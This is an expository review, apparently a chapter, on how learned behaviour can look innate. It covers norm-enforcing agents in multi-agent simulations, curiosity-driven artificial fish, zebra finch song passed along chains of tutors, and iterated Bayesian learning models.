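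### Inferring instincts from a finished society

Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the harmless berry even when alone in an empty room, where nobody could punish them, because their weights had stored the effects of past punishment. An observer who reached one of these foraging societies late in training would see agents avoid both this berry and another kind, and might naturally conclude that they had an inborn distaste for both, as people have for bitter things. Isolating an agent would not correct the mistake. Because the agents had learned to obey, the observer would also see few punitive attacks, and might miss the motive that had produced the obedience.

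The motive for punishing is ambiguous even when the reward is visible. Köster and colleagues say that the reward for punishing a marked agent may represent an inner drive or an outside payment. A villager who chases thieves may enjoy justice or be collecting a bounty, and the simulation uses the same number for both. In a real village, a researcher could stop the bounty and see whether the chases continue.

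In the berry field, agents built in the same way settled on different colours in different groups, so an observer who saw several groups would not mistake one group's preference for blue for an instinct. But if every group zapped grey agents, the observer might call hostility to free-riders an instinct, and Carruthers does count universality as evidence of innateness. The agents had not been given that hostility. They had a general motive to punish with the group, in games where eating without working turned them grey. To detect this motive, the observer would have to change what the group punishes and find that newcomers' punishments change too, as happens when researchers raise identical agents in groups with opposite norms.

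### Removing the motive

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups with and without the motive from the start of training, but did not remove it from a group that already had a norm. Their setup suggests that if they had, the frozen classifiers would still label grey agents as offenders, but agents would gain nothing by acting on the label. The old habit would persist in their weights for a time, then fade as they continued to learn, until they zapped only when it won them food. Free-riding would probably then return.

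The prediction is firmer for the foraging world. Without the reward for punishing marked agents, an agent would lose 20 points each time it punished another. Agents in the populations without taboos quickly stopped punishing, and the others presumably would too. An agent that then tried a taboo berry would gain 4 points and see no harm for 100 steps. Agents would probably go back to eating both the harmless berry and the poisonous one, even though avoiding the poison would be as useful as before.

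A group can also give its members a reason to punish even if they have no built-in drive to do so. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes a design in which language-model agents can pay to punish defectors, and also to punish agents who fail to punish defectors. A rule about how to respond to violations is called a metanorm. Köster and colleagues conjecture that if agents became marked for ignoring an offence, others would learn to punish them for ignoring it. Agents would still need a reason to punish at the last level, but Köster and colleagues suggest that a slight tendency to conform might be enough.

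Some norms need no punishment at all. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses two drivers who meet at a crossing. For example, suppose both get 3 points if both stop. If one goes while the other stops, they get 4 and 1, and if both go, they crash and get nothing. A traffic light shows both drivers red a fifth of the time, and otherwise shows one of them red and the other green. A driver who sees red then knows that the other has green with probability 2/3. If the other driver obeys the light, stopping is worth

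⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1 ≈ 1.67

and going is worth ⅓ × 4 ≈ 1.33. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, and does best to go. Obeying the light therefore pays as long as others obey it. It earns 2.6 points on average, compared with 2 if each driver ignores the light and goes half the time, which is the best that either can do when the other does the same. In this theory a norm spreads because agents compare payoffs and adopt the more successful one. Removing a drive to punish would not affect it, and an observer who inferred such a drive from the orderly traffic would be wrong.

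### When the group punishes the wrong thing

The motive that Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents does not depend on whether a norm does any good. If the founders of a group zapped those who clean the river, a newcomer's classifier would learn that cleaning is an offence, and the newcomer would earn α for each cleaner it zapped. A reformer who zapped the persecutors instead would lose β, which in the cleaning game is worth two apples. The agents would therefore defend a harmful norm as firmly as a useful one. The team did not run this experiment, but accepts that in some games its agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. It regards this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms.

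If the experimenters had made a nourishing berry the only taboo in the foraging world, agents would have learned to avoid it just as they learned to avoid the harmless one, since the punishment is the same. With plenty of other berries to eat, the main loss would have come from the punishing itself. A taboo on a scarce staple food would do more damage, and the agents would have no better way of discovering the harm.

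People may not treat all norms alike. In *Learning how to behave* (2021), participants who had learned one group norm adapted to a new one in every case except one, which involved a norm of actively harming others. They also attributed harmful behaviour to a whole group more readily than helpful behaviour. A model in which every norm is equally easy to learn and replace leaves out this difference.

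### Newcomers and unfamiliar norms

Recent studies have concentrated on how a newcomer works out an existing norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has agents infer rules from the behaviour of experienced agents, with no punishment involved. The agents learn quickly and pass the rules on as members of the group come and go. The paper addresses how agents learn the rules but explicitly leaves open why they would want to comply, which Vinitsky and colleagues handle with a built-in motive.

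*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), like the work of Wynn and colleagues, tests language models on arbitrary norms. It uses 50 invented norms, such as which door to leave by, which way to walk round a room or what shape a queue should take. The model enters a simulated café or shop as a newcomer, with up to nine scripted companions, to run errands. When anyone breaks the norm, a red X that everyone can see appears on the offender for one step. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule. The researchers then fix its final belief and test it in new situations, including layouts it has never seen, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

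The best model tested completed its errands without any violations in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being punished, but they learned little from seeing others be punished or behave properly. The classifier agents were built to use this information, and they did worse when they had only the punishments they could see nearby. Learning from others' punishments may therefore need to be specifically encouraged. Training the language models to predict which actions are permitted, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat, but training in general barely improved their ability to learn from others.

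The newcomers in *NormGym* can only move and wait, and the program issues the sanctions. The benchmark therefore measures whether they learn what a norm forbids and obey it, but not whether they would come to enforce it. Li and colleagues also build a penalty for being sanctioned into the newcomers' reward, so the red X matters to them from the start.

Agents can also learn norms by communicating. According to *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), Tzeng and colleagues showed that agents that tell each other what is expected, or hint at it, establish norms faster than agents that rely on sanctions alone.

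### Whether the motive must be built in

Vinitsky and colleagues assume that people have an intrinsic motive to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. Heyes disputes that this needs a special instinct, as she also does for imitation. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she argues that much early punishment comes from simple reactions that people share with other animals. Approved behaviour is usually common, so a child finds it familiar, and animals tend to like what is familiar. Unexpected behaviour is unpleasant, and people who feel bad are less friendly. A child might therefore be hostile to people who break norms without understanding norms or wanting to punish as others do.

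How people punish also depends on how they see others punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others respond to some violations pick up general rules for enforcement and apply them to new violations. Metanorms, the norms for responding to violations, differ widely between societies, which suggests that people learn at least part of them. This is equally compatible with Heyes's view and with a built-in motive like the one in the berry field, whose agents also learn whom to punish.

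A simulation could distinguish the two accounts. Two agents would grow up in a group that behaves uniformly but never punishes anyone. One, the classifier, would have a motive to punish with the group, and the other would have only a general liking for familiar sights. Then a stranger with odd habits would arrive. The classifier has never seen punishment, so it should leave the stranger alone. The other agent might punish the stranger anyway.

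## Artificial fish that prefer their own group without a social drive

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, raised simulated fish in small groups and found that they later preferred fish of the colour they had grown up with. The reward function included no term for other fish. Designers therefore do not always have to build in a preference for the familiar, which Heyes uses to explain hostility to norm-breakers.

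### Controlled rearing in animals

Controlled rearing means raising an animal in an environment where the experimenter chooses everything it experiences, as Wood and colleagues did in their chick study of object permanence. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) describes one such chamber, a white plastic box 66 cm long, 42 cm wide and 69 cm high, with screens on two opposite walls. The chick never encounters a solid object, and it is fed grain because grain does not keep a fixed shape. At first it sees only a single virtual object rotating on one of the screens, so anything it seems to know about objects must come from that object or be inborn.

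McGraw and colleagues based their experiment on a controlled-rearing study of zebrafish, small striped fish that swim in loose groups called shoals. A UT Austin news release, *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (2004), describes the study. Raymond Engeszer, Michael Ryan and David Parichy used ordinary striped zebrafish and nacre, a mutant type that lacks stripes because of a tiny change in one gene. They raised each test fish with three companions, either all of its own type or all of the other. When the fish was mature, they put it in the middle of a three-part tank, with four striped fish at one end and four nacre fish at the other. Plastic partitions blocked smells and sounds.

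The fish stayed mostly near the type they had grown up with, regardless of their own appearance. Some spent 595 of the 600 seconds there. According to the review *Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae*, fish raised alone preferred neither type. Because the team had paired fish with companions of both types, an inborn preference for their own type could not explain the result.

### A copy of the tank

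In a digital twin experiment, researchers rebuild an animal's surroundings in a video game engine, raise an artificial animal there and give it the same test the real animal took. The upbringing and the test both have to match, because otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from what the animals had seen or how they were tested rather than how they learn.

McGraw and colleagues' fish has a body 1.2 units long and a forward-facing camera that produces 64-by-64-pixel images. At each step it can move forward or stay in place, and it can turn about two degrees left or right or keep its heading. It swims in a single plane, as zebrafish do in the shallow water that laboratories often use. It is given no information about what a fish is or how its movements change what it sees.

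It learns by PPO, the algorithm used in Goal Cycle, and its only reward is curiosity. One network, the encoder, condenses each image into a short list of numbers, x. A second network looks at the lists for two successive images and guesses which action the fish took between them. This trains the encoder to keep the features that the fish's own actions affect. A third network predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and the fish receives the error as its reward:

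reward = η × ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖²

Here x̂ₜ₊₁ is the prediction, xₜ₊₁ is the encoder's actual output, and η is the strength of the curiosity, which the team set to 1. The auxiliary loss in Goal Cycle also came from predicting the next image, but that error was only used to train the network. The fish also receives the error as a reward, so it learns to go where its predictions fail.

The team raised four orange fish in one small white virtual cup and four blue fish in another, for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each fish had its own network with random starting weights. The learning rate fell steadily during training, and the team froze the weights before the test.

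Unlike the zebrafish, these fish lived only with companions of their own colour. Real animals raised this way might have been born preferring their own kind, but the designers gave each simulated fish no information about its own colour.

### Which colour the fish chose

For the choice test, the team put one fish in the centre of a virtual tank, facing a random direction, with an orange shoal on one side and a blue shoal on the other. The fish in both shoals made the same swimming movements but stayed in place, so the shoals differed only in colour. Each of the eight fish took 1,000 trials of 3,000 steps.

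On average, the eight fish spent 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Five spent more than 90 per cent of their time there, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 per cent. When the team put all of them in one tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour than to the others.

The published statistics are slightly off. The average could not have been much above 85 per cent, even if the five fish with the strongest preference had never left their own colour. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.00001 for the group, but its test statistic, t = 5.27 with eight fish, corresponds to about 0.001. Fish from the same cup had also influenced each other's development, so the experiment is closer to two independent cases than to eight. Still, every fish preferred its own group, and the two groups preferred opposite colours,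 so a general attraction to orange or blue cannot explain the result.

In the team's follow-up, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) report that real zebrafish spent only about 62 per cent of their time with the familiar type. They suspect that the artificial fish were more sociable because curiosity was their only need, whereas real fish also have to eat and keep to a comfortable temperature.

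### What the preference depended on

Unlike the 2023 study, the follow-up removed parts of the system to see what mattered. Fish that grew up alone in the cup, with the same curiosity, showed little or no preference in either test. Fish that grew up in groups but had their curiosity cut from 1 to 0.001 generally did not develop a preference either. The kind of curiosity mattered much less. All four versions tested, including one that rewards the fish for images unlike those it has seen before, produced a preference for the familiar group.

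An earlier simulation gave similar results. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, raised ten bird-like agents together in a fenced field with grass and trees, and another ten alone. They measured grouping as the average distance to the nearest neighbour divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. Agents raised together scored 0.40, while those raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another. Agents with a curiosity strength of 0.01 did not group.

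The weak-curiosity results are less informative than they look. Curiosity was the fish's only reward, so reducing it to almost nothing left them with little reason to learn. Lee and colleagues' agents also received a small penalty for every movement, which may have outweighed weak curiosity and taught them to stay still. These tests show that the agents needed some reward to learn, but a different reward might have worked as well. The results from fish raised alone are more informative, because those fish had the same reward and lacked only companions.

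According to both teams, curiosity, a taste for the unpredictable, produces a liking for the familiar because other fish are the hardest things in a cup to predict. A curious fish therefore learns to keep them in view. The researchers then freeze its weights, so during the test it cannot lose interest in its companions and keeps approaching the sight it learned to approach. They expect that it would have moved on to something new if learning had continued. The frozen weights represent the sensitive periods of real animals, such as the time just after hatching when a chick becomes attached to what it sees.

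The designers therefore supplied two important conditions: surroundings where companions were the most interesting thing, and a point at which learning stopped. The plain white cup may not have been essential, since fish also grouped when McGraw and colleagues raised them over a virtual sea floor with shadows and drifting particles. Companions may not have special status for such an agent either, since agents that Lee and colleagues raised alone with one randomly moving object later preferred it to objects of another colour or shape.

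The follow-up also compared how the fish learned to shoal. A rule that fits real zebrafish gives the probability that a fish turns towards the side with N₁ neighbours when there are N₂ on the other:

P = p × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

The parameter p is the share of time a fish spends responding to others. In zebrafish it rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two neighbours on its left and one on its right therefore turns left about 59 per cent of the time. In the artificial fish, p also rose during training and ended at least as high. A biologist who saw only this curve could easily conclude that the fish had an instinct that matures with age.

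The artificial fish did not match zebrafish exactly. Under the rule, three fish on one side and none on the other should attract a fish no more strongly than a single fish would. Zebrafish behave this way, but the artificial fish turned more often towards three. They also tended to swim in front of or behind each other, whereas zebrafish swim side by side as well. The team attributes this to the artificial fish's forward-facing camera, since zebrafish have an eye on each side. An agent's initial body can therefore shape its social behaviour without any social drive.

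### What real fish have from birth

McGraw and colleagues conclude that general learning and curiosity are enough to produce fish-like social behaviour, but acknowledge that they have not shown that these are necessary. They also speculate that evolution would not have needed to discover special mechanisms for social behaviour. That goes further than their evidence, because a mechanism that produces a behaviour in a simulation may not be the one that produces it in the animal.

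There is good evidence that zebrafish do have an inborn social response. Larsch and Baier (2018), in *Biological Motion as an Innate Perceptual Mechanism Driving Social Affiliation*, projected black dots onto a screen for young zebrafish. The fish shoaled with a dot for hours as long as the dot moved in the stop-and-start rhythm of a swimming zebrafish, even without the shape or markings of a fish. Fish raised in isolation were also tuned to this motion.

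Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, found neurons in the thalamus that respond to this motion but hardly at all to smooth movement. Some cells in this region connect to parts of the hypothalamus that are involved in social behaviour in many animals. When the researchers destroyed the region, fish were less attracted to others but still avoided those that came too close. The neurons were present in week-old larvae, which do not yet shoal, and in larvae that had grown up in isolation. These neurons resemble the crude detectors for one's own kind that Byrnes expects in the brainstem.

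The two lines of evidence are consistent if zebrafish are born attracted to fish-like motion but learn what their companions look like. This would make sense under Le's model of evolution, in which genes tend to fix whatever never changes and leave the rest to learning. The way zebrafish swim presumably changes less than the markings of a particular shoal.

An isolated zebrafish responds to another fish's motion, but the artificial fish raised alone mostly ignored other fish. If the researchers had compared only animals raised in groups, they would have missed this difference, and the simulation would have seemed a nearly complete explanation.

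Other digital twins have also failed to match the animal. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared newborn chicks with curiosity-driven artificial agents. The agents developed a preference much like imprinting, but they tended to recognise their object only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks could also recognise theirs from new ones. The chicks also differed far less from one another than the agents did. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024) extends the method to recognising an object against new backgrounds. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) trains networks on the images an agent records as it moves through a virtual chamber, which tests what a network can learn from those images independently of how well it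 explores.

In a 2026 talk, Samantha Wood attributed animals' abilities to flexible, general networks in highly specialised bodies. On this view, much can be inborn, but most of it is in the body. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, which summarises a 2026 paper, treats more of behaviour as inborn. It reports that animals able to move around soon after birth, such as chicks and turtles, start life with many interacting biases.

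### Wanting to understand and wanting to be understood

Curiosity does not always make agents sociable. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulated an experiment in which two people move markers along a circular line and feel a buzz whenever their own marker crosses something. If it crosses the other person's marker, both people feel the buzz. If it crosses a stationary object, or a "shadow" that moves at a fixed distance from the other person's marker, only one of them feels it. The buzz is always the same, yet pairs of people spend most of their time with each other.

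At each of the 100 steps in an episode, the simulated agents move left, move right or stay still. They observe their own position and whether they just received a buzz. In most of the experiments they have no task, and the researchers vary only the built-in reward.

The drive to understand is a form of curiosity. A small network predicts whether the next step will bring a buzz and gives its confidence, c. The agent's reward is 1 − c if the prediction is correct and c raised to a power n if it is wrong, so the agent gains from being right when it is unsure and from being wrong when it is sure. Around the 200th training iteration, agents with only this drive strongly preferred each other, but the preference soon disappeared. Fernando and colleagues explain that any predictor has weaknesses, so an agent can find surprises even at a stationary object through the way it approaches and leaves.

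They then tried three versions of a drive to be understood:

- **Imitation.** The agent earns reward if it produces a pattern of buzzes by moving and then, while still, feels the same pattern. It also earns reward for feeling a pattern while still and then reproducing it.
- **Influence and impressionability.** The patterns need not match, but each must help to predict the other. The reward is the recent increase in mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another.
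- **Anticipation.** The reward is the same as for influence and impressionability, but the agents act two steps late, so they have to anticipate each other.

All three led to a lasting preference for the other agent over its shadow and the stationary object. A stationary object cannot start a pattern while the agent is still, so it offers no reward. The researchers thus gave the agents a social drive without a detector for other agents. Rewarding influence alone also worked, because agents that stayed close took turns influencing each other.

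The second part of the drive mattered when there was a task. Only one agent knew which half of the line its partner should be in, and it earned reward when the partner was there. The partner earned nothing for its position. With both parts of the drive, the first agent learned to steer its partner by interacting with it. Without the drive, the partner did not cooperate, and with influence alone, the pair did worse than with both parts.

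"Understood" overstates what the agents did, which was to match patterns of buzzes, and they had learned to deal with only one particular partner. The proposal that humans evolved such a drive also rests partly on newborns copying facial expressions, which the larger study by Oostenbroek and colleagues did not confirm. Still, in this small simulated world, curiosity alone did not produce the lasting attachment that the other drives did.

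### The no-drive control

A no-drive control is an agent raised exactly like the one under test but without the social term in its reward. In the formula for a specification, this means setting w to zero and changing nothing else. Suppose a researcher proposes that zebrafish have an instinct to stay with their own group, writes it as a reward for being near fish of a familiar colour, and tests it in the virtual cup. The fish might spend 90 per cent of their time with their own group, but the control would probably reach about 86 per cent without the instinct, so the result would be almost no evidence for the specification.

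The control must still be able to learn. If the researcher removed curiosity along with the social term, the control would behave like the fish with almost no curiosity, and nearly any specification would seem to explain a great deal. The control must also grow up in the same world as the fish it is compared with. Curiosity produced a social preference in the cup but no lasting one on the line, so a researcher cannot use a control result from someone else's simulation.

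When learning stops also matters. If Fernando and colleagues had frozen their curious agents at iteration 200, those agents might have looked as attached to each other as the fish did. A researcher should therefore test the control at several points in training and let some agents keep learning.

If the control behaves like the agent with the drive, the drive is unnecessary for that behaviour in that world, though a real animal might still have it. The researcher then needs a test on which the two should differ. For zebrafish, one such test is to raise the fish in isolation. If fish are innately attracted to fish-like motion, an isolated fish should approach a moving dot, while curiosity alone gives little reason to expect this.

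In the village, the control would be a child with curiosity but no care drive. It might spend a lot of time with the sick, because people in distress are hard to predict, and so see more of the adults who help them. If it then helped the sick, helping would not require a care drive, but the researcher would still have to vary what the adults do to learn whether the child had copied them.

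## Zebra finches raised without a tutor, and chains of learners

A researcher can discover a zebrafish's inborn response to fish-like motion by testing a single animal raised alone. Zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, inherit tendencies that an isolated bird does not show. A male that grows up without hearing adult males sings an abnormal song. But when Fehér, Wang and colleagues had young birds learn such songs and then teach other young birds, the songs moved towards normal ones within three to four generations (*De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, 2009).

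### A bird with nothing to copy

Only male zebra finches sing, and they learn by imitating adult males. A normal song consists of short, distinct syllables in a fixed order. To raise 17 males without a tutor, the team removed the father when the chicks were seven days old and left them with their mother until day 29. Each male then lived alone in a soundproof box until at least day 120. The chicks had heard their father for a week, but zebra finches do not imitate songs they hear before day 20.

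These isolates sang with an irregular rhythm, harsh notes, and some drawn-out or stuttered syllables. The team compared them with 52 males from two long-established laboratory colonies, whose song it calls "wild-type". It attributes the difference mainly to the missing tutor rather than to the lack of company.

*Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning* describes spotted antbirds that grew up in silence, or hearing only another species, and still sang like wild ones. Raising a single antbird in isolation is enough to reveal this instinct, but raising a single zebra finch that way would suggest that normal song depends entirely on tradition.

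### Passing an abnormal song on

Fehér and colleagues housed each of 13 young males with an unrelated isolate, one of six. Each pair spent 90 days in a soundproof box, so the pupil never heard normal song, and no female was present to respond to its singing. Some pupils then became tutors themselves. The lineages lasted two to five generations, with eight birds in the later generations.

The team measured three features of each song: its texture, how long a sound stayed nearly the same, and its rhythm. It scored each feature along the direction in which the songs varied most, which separated isolates from wild-type males. The table gives the average scores, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the two groups the later pupils had closed.

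| Feature | Isolates | First pupils | Later pupils | Wild-type males | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound texture | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 | 75% |
| Length of steady sounds | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 77% |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 | 44% |

Ten of the 13 first pupils sang more like wild-type males than their tutors did on all three features. The evidence for further progress in later pupils is weaker, because a direct comparison of first and later pupils found a significant difference only in the length of steady sounds. The later pupils' sound texture did not differ significantly from wild-type, but a test with eight birds could easily have missed a difference.

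The team also founded a colony in a soundproofed old refrigerator with one isolate male and three unrelated females, and isolated it from other birds for two years. The founder fathered only one clutch. One of his sons then paired with another founding female, and most later birds probably descended from them. As in the one-to-one lineages, the colony's songs approached the wild type, but their rhythm came closer to it, perhaps because young birds also copied their siblings and the females' calls. The team judged the outcome only qualitatively because there was a single colony.

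### What the pupils changed

The pupils usually copied every syllable of their tutor's song and invented none. They reproduced syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds accurately but shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 to 243 milliseconds. If one syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils used it less, and it made up only 20 to 30 per cent of theirs.

Copying errors alone would not explain these changes, because random errors would scatter the songs in all directions, and most pupils' songs moved towards the wild type. Such errors are common in zebra finches. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* reports that between 12 per cent and about half of a song's elements have no match in any tutor's song.

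The isolates presumably had the same inborn tendencies as their pupils, since both came from the same breeding colony. But these tendencies affect how a bird copies, and the isolates had no song to copy. The tendencies became visible only when other birds learned from the isolates, so a chain of learners can reveal a bias that a single isolated bird does not.

Fehér and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation:

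pupil's song = c × tutor's song + the pupil's own contribution

If c is 1, errors accumulate and the song can drift without limit. If c is below 1, each pupil pulls the song towards the same long-run form. The team estimated c at 0.86, with an uncertainty of 0.15. At that value, more than half the distance to the long-run form would remain after four generations (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55). The measured songs changed faster than that, so the equation fits the direction of change better than its speed.

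The experiment does not show what the pupils themselves contribute. They might inherit a preference for certain songs, find long, monotonous syllables hard to remember or produce, or react to their tutor. Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021), in *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches*, studied 160 tutor-pupil pairs and found that pupils improvised more when their tutor's song had little variety. Foster pupils copied as accurately as the tutors' own offspring, so genetic differences between families did not explain how well pupils copied.

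A lineage also recovers only what the learners' biases favour. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes a zoo population of regent honeyeaters in which only two males, both born in the wild, still sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains. In the first year of tutoring, no young bird learned it, whether the researchers played recordings or housed a large group with a tutor. After they changed the method, 42 per cent of the males learned it. The descendants of isolated finches developed song typical of their species without an expert, but nothing would lead a lineage of honeyeaters to that particular local song without a tutor.

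In her dissertation, *Evolution of song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér presents the finch result as the first laboratory demonstration of cumulative cultural evolution in a nonhuman animal. But Mesoudi and Thornton's definition requires the changes to improve performance, and the team did not test whether females prefer the later songs.

### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the long-run behaviour of a chain of learners. Each learner starts with the same prior, the probability it gives each possible behaviour before seeing anyone. It watches the previous learner, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, adopts a behaviour and demonstrates it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish first assumed that learners sample, so a learner that gives a behaviour a probability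 of 93 per cent adopts it 93 per cent of the time.

Suppose that the children in the village can learn to share food or to hoard it, and that their prior is 0.6 for sharing and 0.4 for hoarding. Each child sees one act by one adult, and 10 per cent of the time the act is misleading, so that a sharer seems to hoard or a hoarder seems to share. After seeing an act of sharing, the child's probability for sharing is

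0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

After seeing an act of hoarding, it is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

A sharer usually shows sharing, so a child who learns from a sharer becomes one with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.85. For a child who learns from a hoarder, the probability is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.22. If x is the long-run probability of sharing, it must stay the same from one generation to the next:

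x = 0.85x + 0.22 × (1 − x)

The solution is 0.6, which is the prior. The chain reaches it from either starting point:

| Generation after the founder | Founder shares | Founder hoards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any number of behaviours and any amount of evidence, as long as the chain can move between behaviours. The founder's behaviour supplies information only once, whereas the prior influences every generation. Once a generation behaves in the proportions that the prior predicts, the next generation sees what its prior led it to expect, so on average its behaviour does not change.

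Accurate copying slows this down. If acts are misleading only 1 per cent of the time, the founder's influence takes about 16 generations to halve. After four generations, a chain that began with a hoarder would have only a 9 per cent chance of sharing, although the prior probability of sharing is 0.6. If acts are never misleading, the founder's behaviour lasts for ever.

Learning from several people also changes the result. If each child in a large village sees one act from each of two randomly chosen adults, and takes both as evidence of a single custom, the same calculation gives a long-run rate of about 71 per cent instead of 60. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, examines whether populations converge to the prior. According to Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, the prior influences the long-run distribution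 in most models of this kind but does not match it exactly.

Even a perfect match would not show that the prior is inborn. Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior combines everything that makes a behaviour easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits, general learning methods and experience in other areas. A child might lean towards sharing because of a care drive, or because turn-taking games made sharing easy to understand.

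### Learners who pick the likeliest behaviour

Learners might instead always adopt the behaviour they consider most probable. Griffiths and Kalish find both assumptions reasonable, because people in experiments often choose in proportion to their beliefs, and picking the most probable option gives the best chance of being right. Griffiths and Kalish also note that some ways of training neural networks amount to picking the most probable hypothesis, so this case may be relevant to simulated agents.

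With a prior of 0.6 for sharing and acts that mislead 10 per cent of the time, a child who sees hoarding gives hoarding a probability of 0.86 and therefore hoards. A child who sees sharing also copies it, so the prior has no effect. The chance of switching is 10 per cent in either direction, so the chain settles at a 0.5 probability of sharing. The same would happen with any prior for sharing between 0.5 and 0.9.

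Now suppose that acts mislead 45 per cent of the time. When a child sees hoarding, it compares

sharing: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27
hoarding: 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22

A child who sees someone not share concludes that sharing is still more likely, and so shares. A child who sees sharing also shares, so everyone after the founder shares, whatever the founder did. The table shows how often people share in the long run under the two ways of choosing.

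| Prior for sharing | Misleading acts | Learners who sample | Learners who pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.56 | 45% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 95% | 100% |

An observer who found everyone sharing could not tell whether the children were strongly or only slightly biased towards it, and one who found an even split might conclude that they had no bias.

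Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed this magnifying effect for languages. They considered learners with a bias towards regular word forms over irregular exceptions. Some bias had to exist, but its strength made no difference to how regular the languages became. The languages became more regular when each learner saw fewer examples, because the bias has more influence when evidence is scarce, as it does when evidence is unreliable.

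Something similar happens with people. Kirby describes an experiment in which he and Tamariz asked each participant to reproduce a drawing made by the one before. The drawings became steadily simpler when participants had to draw from memory, but stayed as complex as the original when they could see the drawing they were copying. The preference for simplicity might be too weak to detect in a single copy, but it became obvious over a chain of copies.

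### Universal behaviour without a strong instinct

Suppose next that children inherit the strength of their bias. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) argue in *Culture shapes the evolution of cognition* that culture tends to prevent evolution from turning a useful bias into a strict instinct.

In the simplest version of their model, which Kirby describes, there are two types of language. Many genes, each with a small effect, together determine a learner's bias towards one or the other. Learners acquire their language from a random member of the previous generation, and those whose language best matches that of their own generation pass on their genes. One population began with learners who could acquire only the first type, and another with learners who had no preference. Both began in a culture where slightly more people spoke the first type. Eventually, almost everyone in both populations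 spoke it, but their inborn preference for it was very weak.

In the table above, children with a prior of 0.56 and children with a prior of 0.99 behave identically when acts mislead 45 per cent of the time, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Mutations then accumulate, and strong biases weaken because most combinations of genes give a moderate bias. When the modellers removed culture, so that a learner's bias alone determined its language, strong constraints did evolve.

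Thompson, Kirby and Smith conclude that a universal behaviour does not imply a strong inborn constraint, and they extend this beyond language to any behaviour that involves culture. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the same point about features that nearly all languages share. Byrnes and Carruthers treat universality as evidence that a trait is inborn. If Thompson, Kirby and Smith are right, universality may still indicate some bias, but it is little evidence of how strong that bias is.

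Kirby reports that the result held under a wide range of assumptions. It would not hold in a chain where each learner samples and learns from one person, because a behaviour then becomes nearly universal only if the bias towards it is strong. Le's model also favours strong instincts, since evolution makes unchanging choices innate when an individual that has to learn them may fail. In the language model, by contrast, weakly biased learners acquire the common language as reliably as strongly biased ones, so a strict instinct has no advantage. Smith (2018) reviews several such models in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* and concludes that the outcome depends on how far culture hides individual biases from selection. In the village, a strong care drive is therefore more likely to evolve if children without it often fail to learn to help.

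### Starting a village without experts

To test a specification, a researcher could start the village with no experts, so that the first agents have nobody to copy. Cook and colleagues' in-weights chains began this way, though without a social drive. The researcher would need to choose these founders carefully. In the finch experiment, Fehér and colleagues could ignore the week their isolates spent with their fathers only because earlier research had shown that chicks that young do not learn songs. Simulated founders need to start with random weights, or to have trained only in worlds without helpers, which rules out pretrained language models.

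The researcher should judge the specification by later generations as well as by the founders. Agents with a care drive and no examples may help in strange ways, as Byrnes expects, just as the isolates sang strange songs. Their successors might turn this behavior into something more familiar. But later generations can copy the founders, so removing experts at the start does not rule out copying after the first generation.

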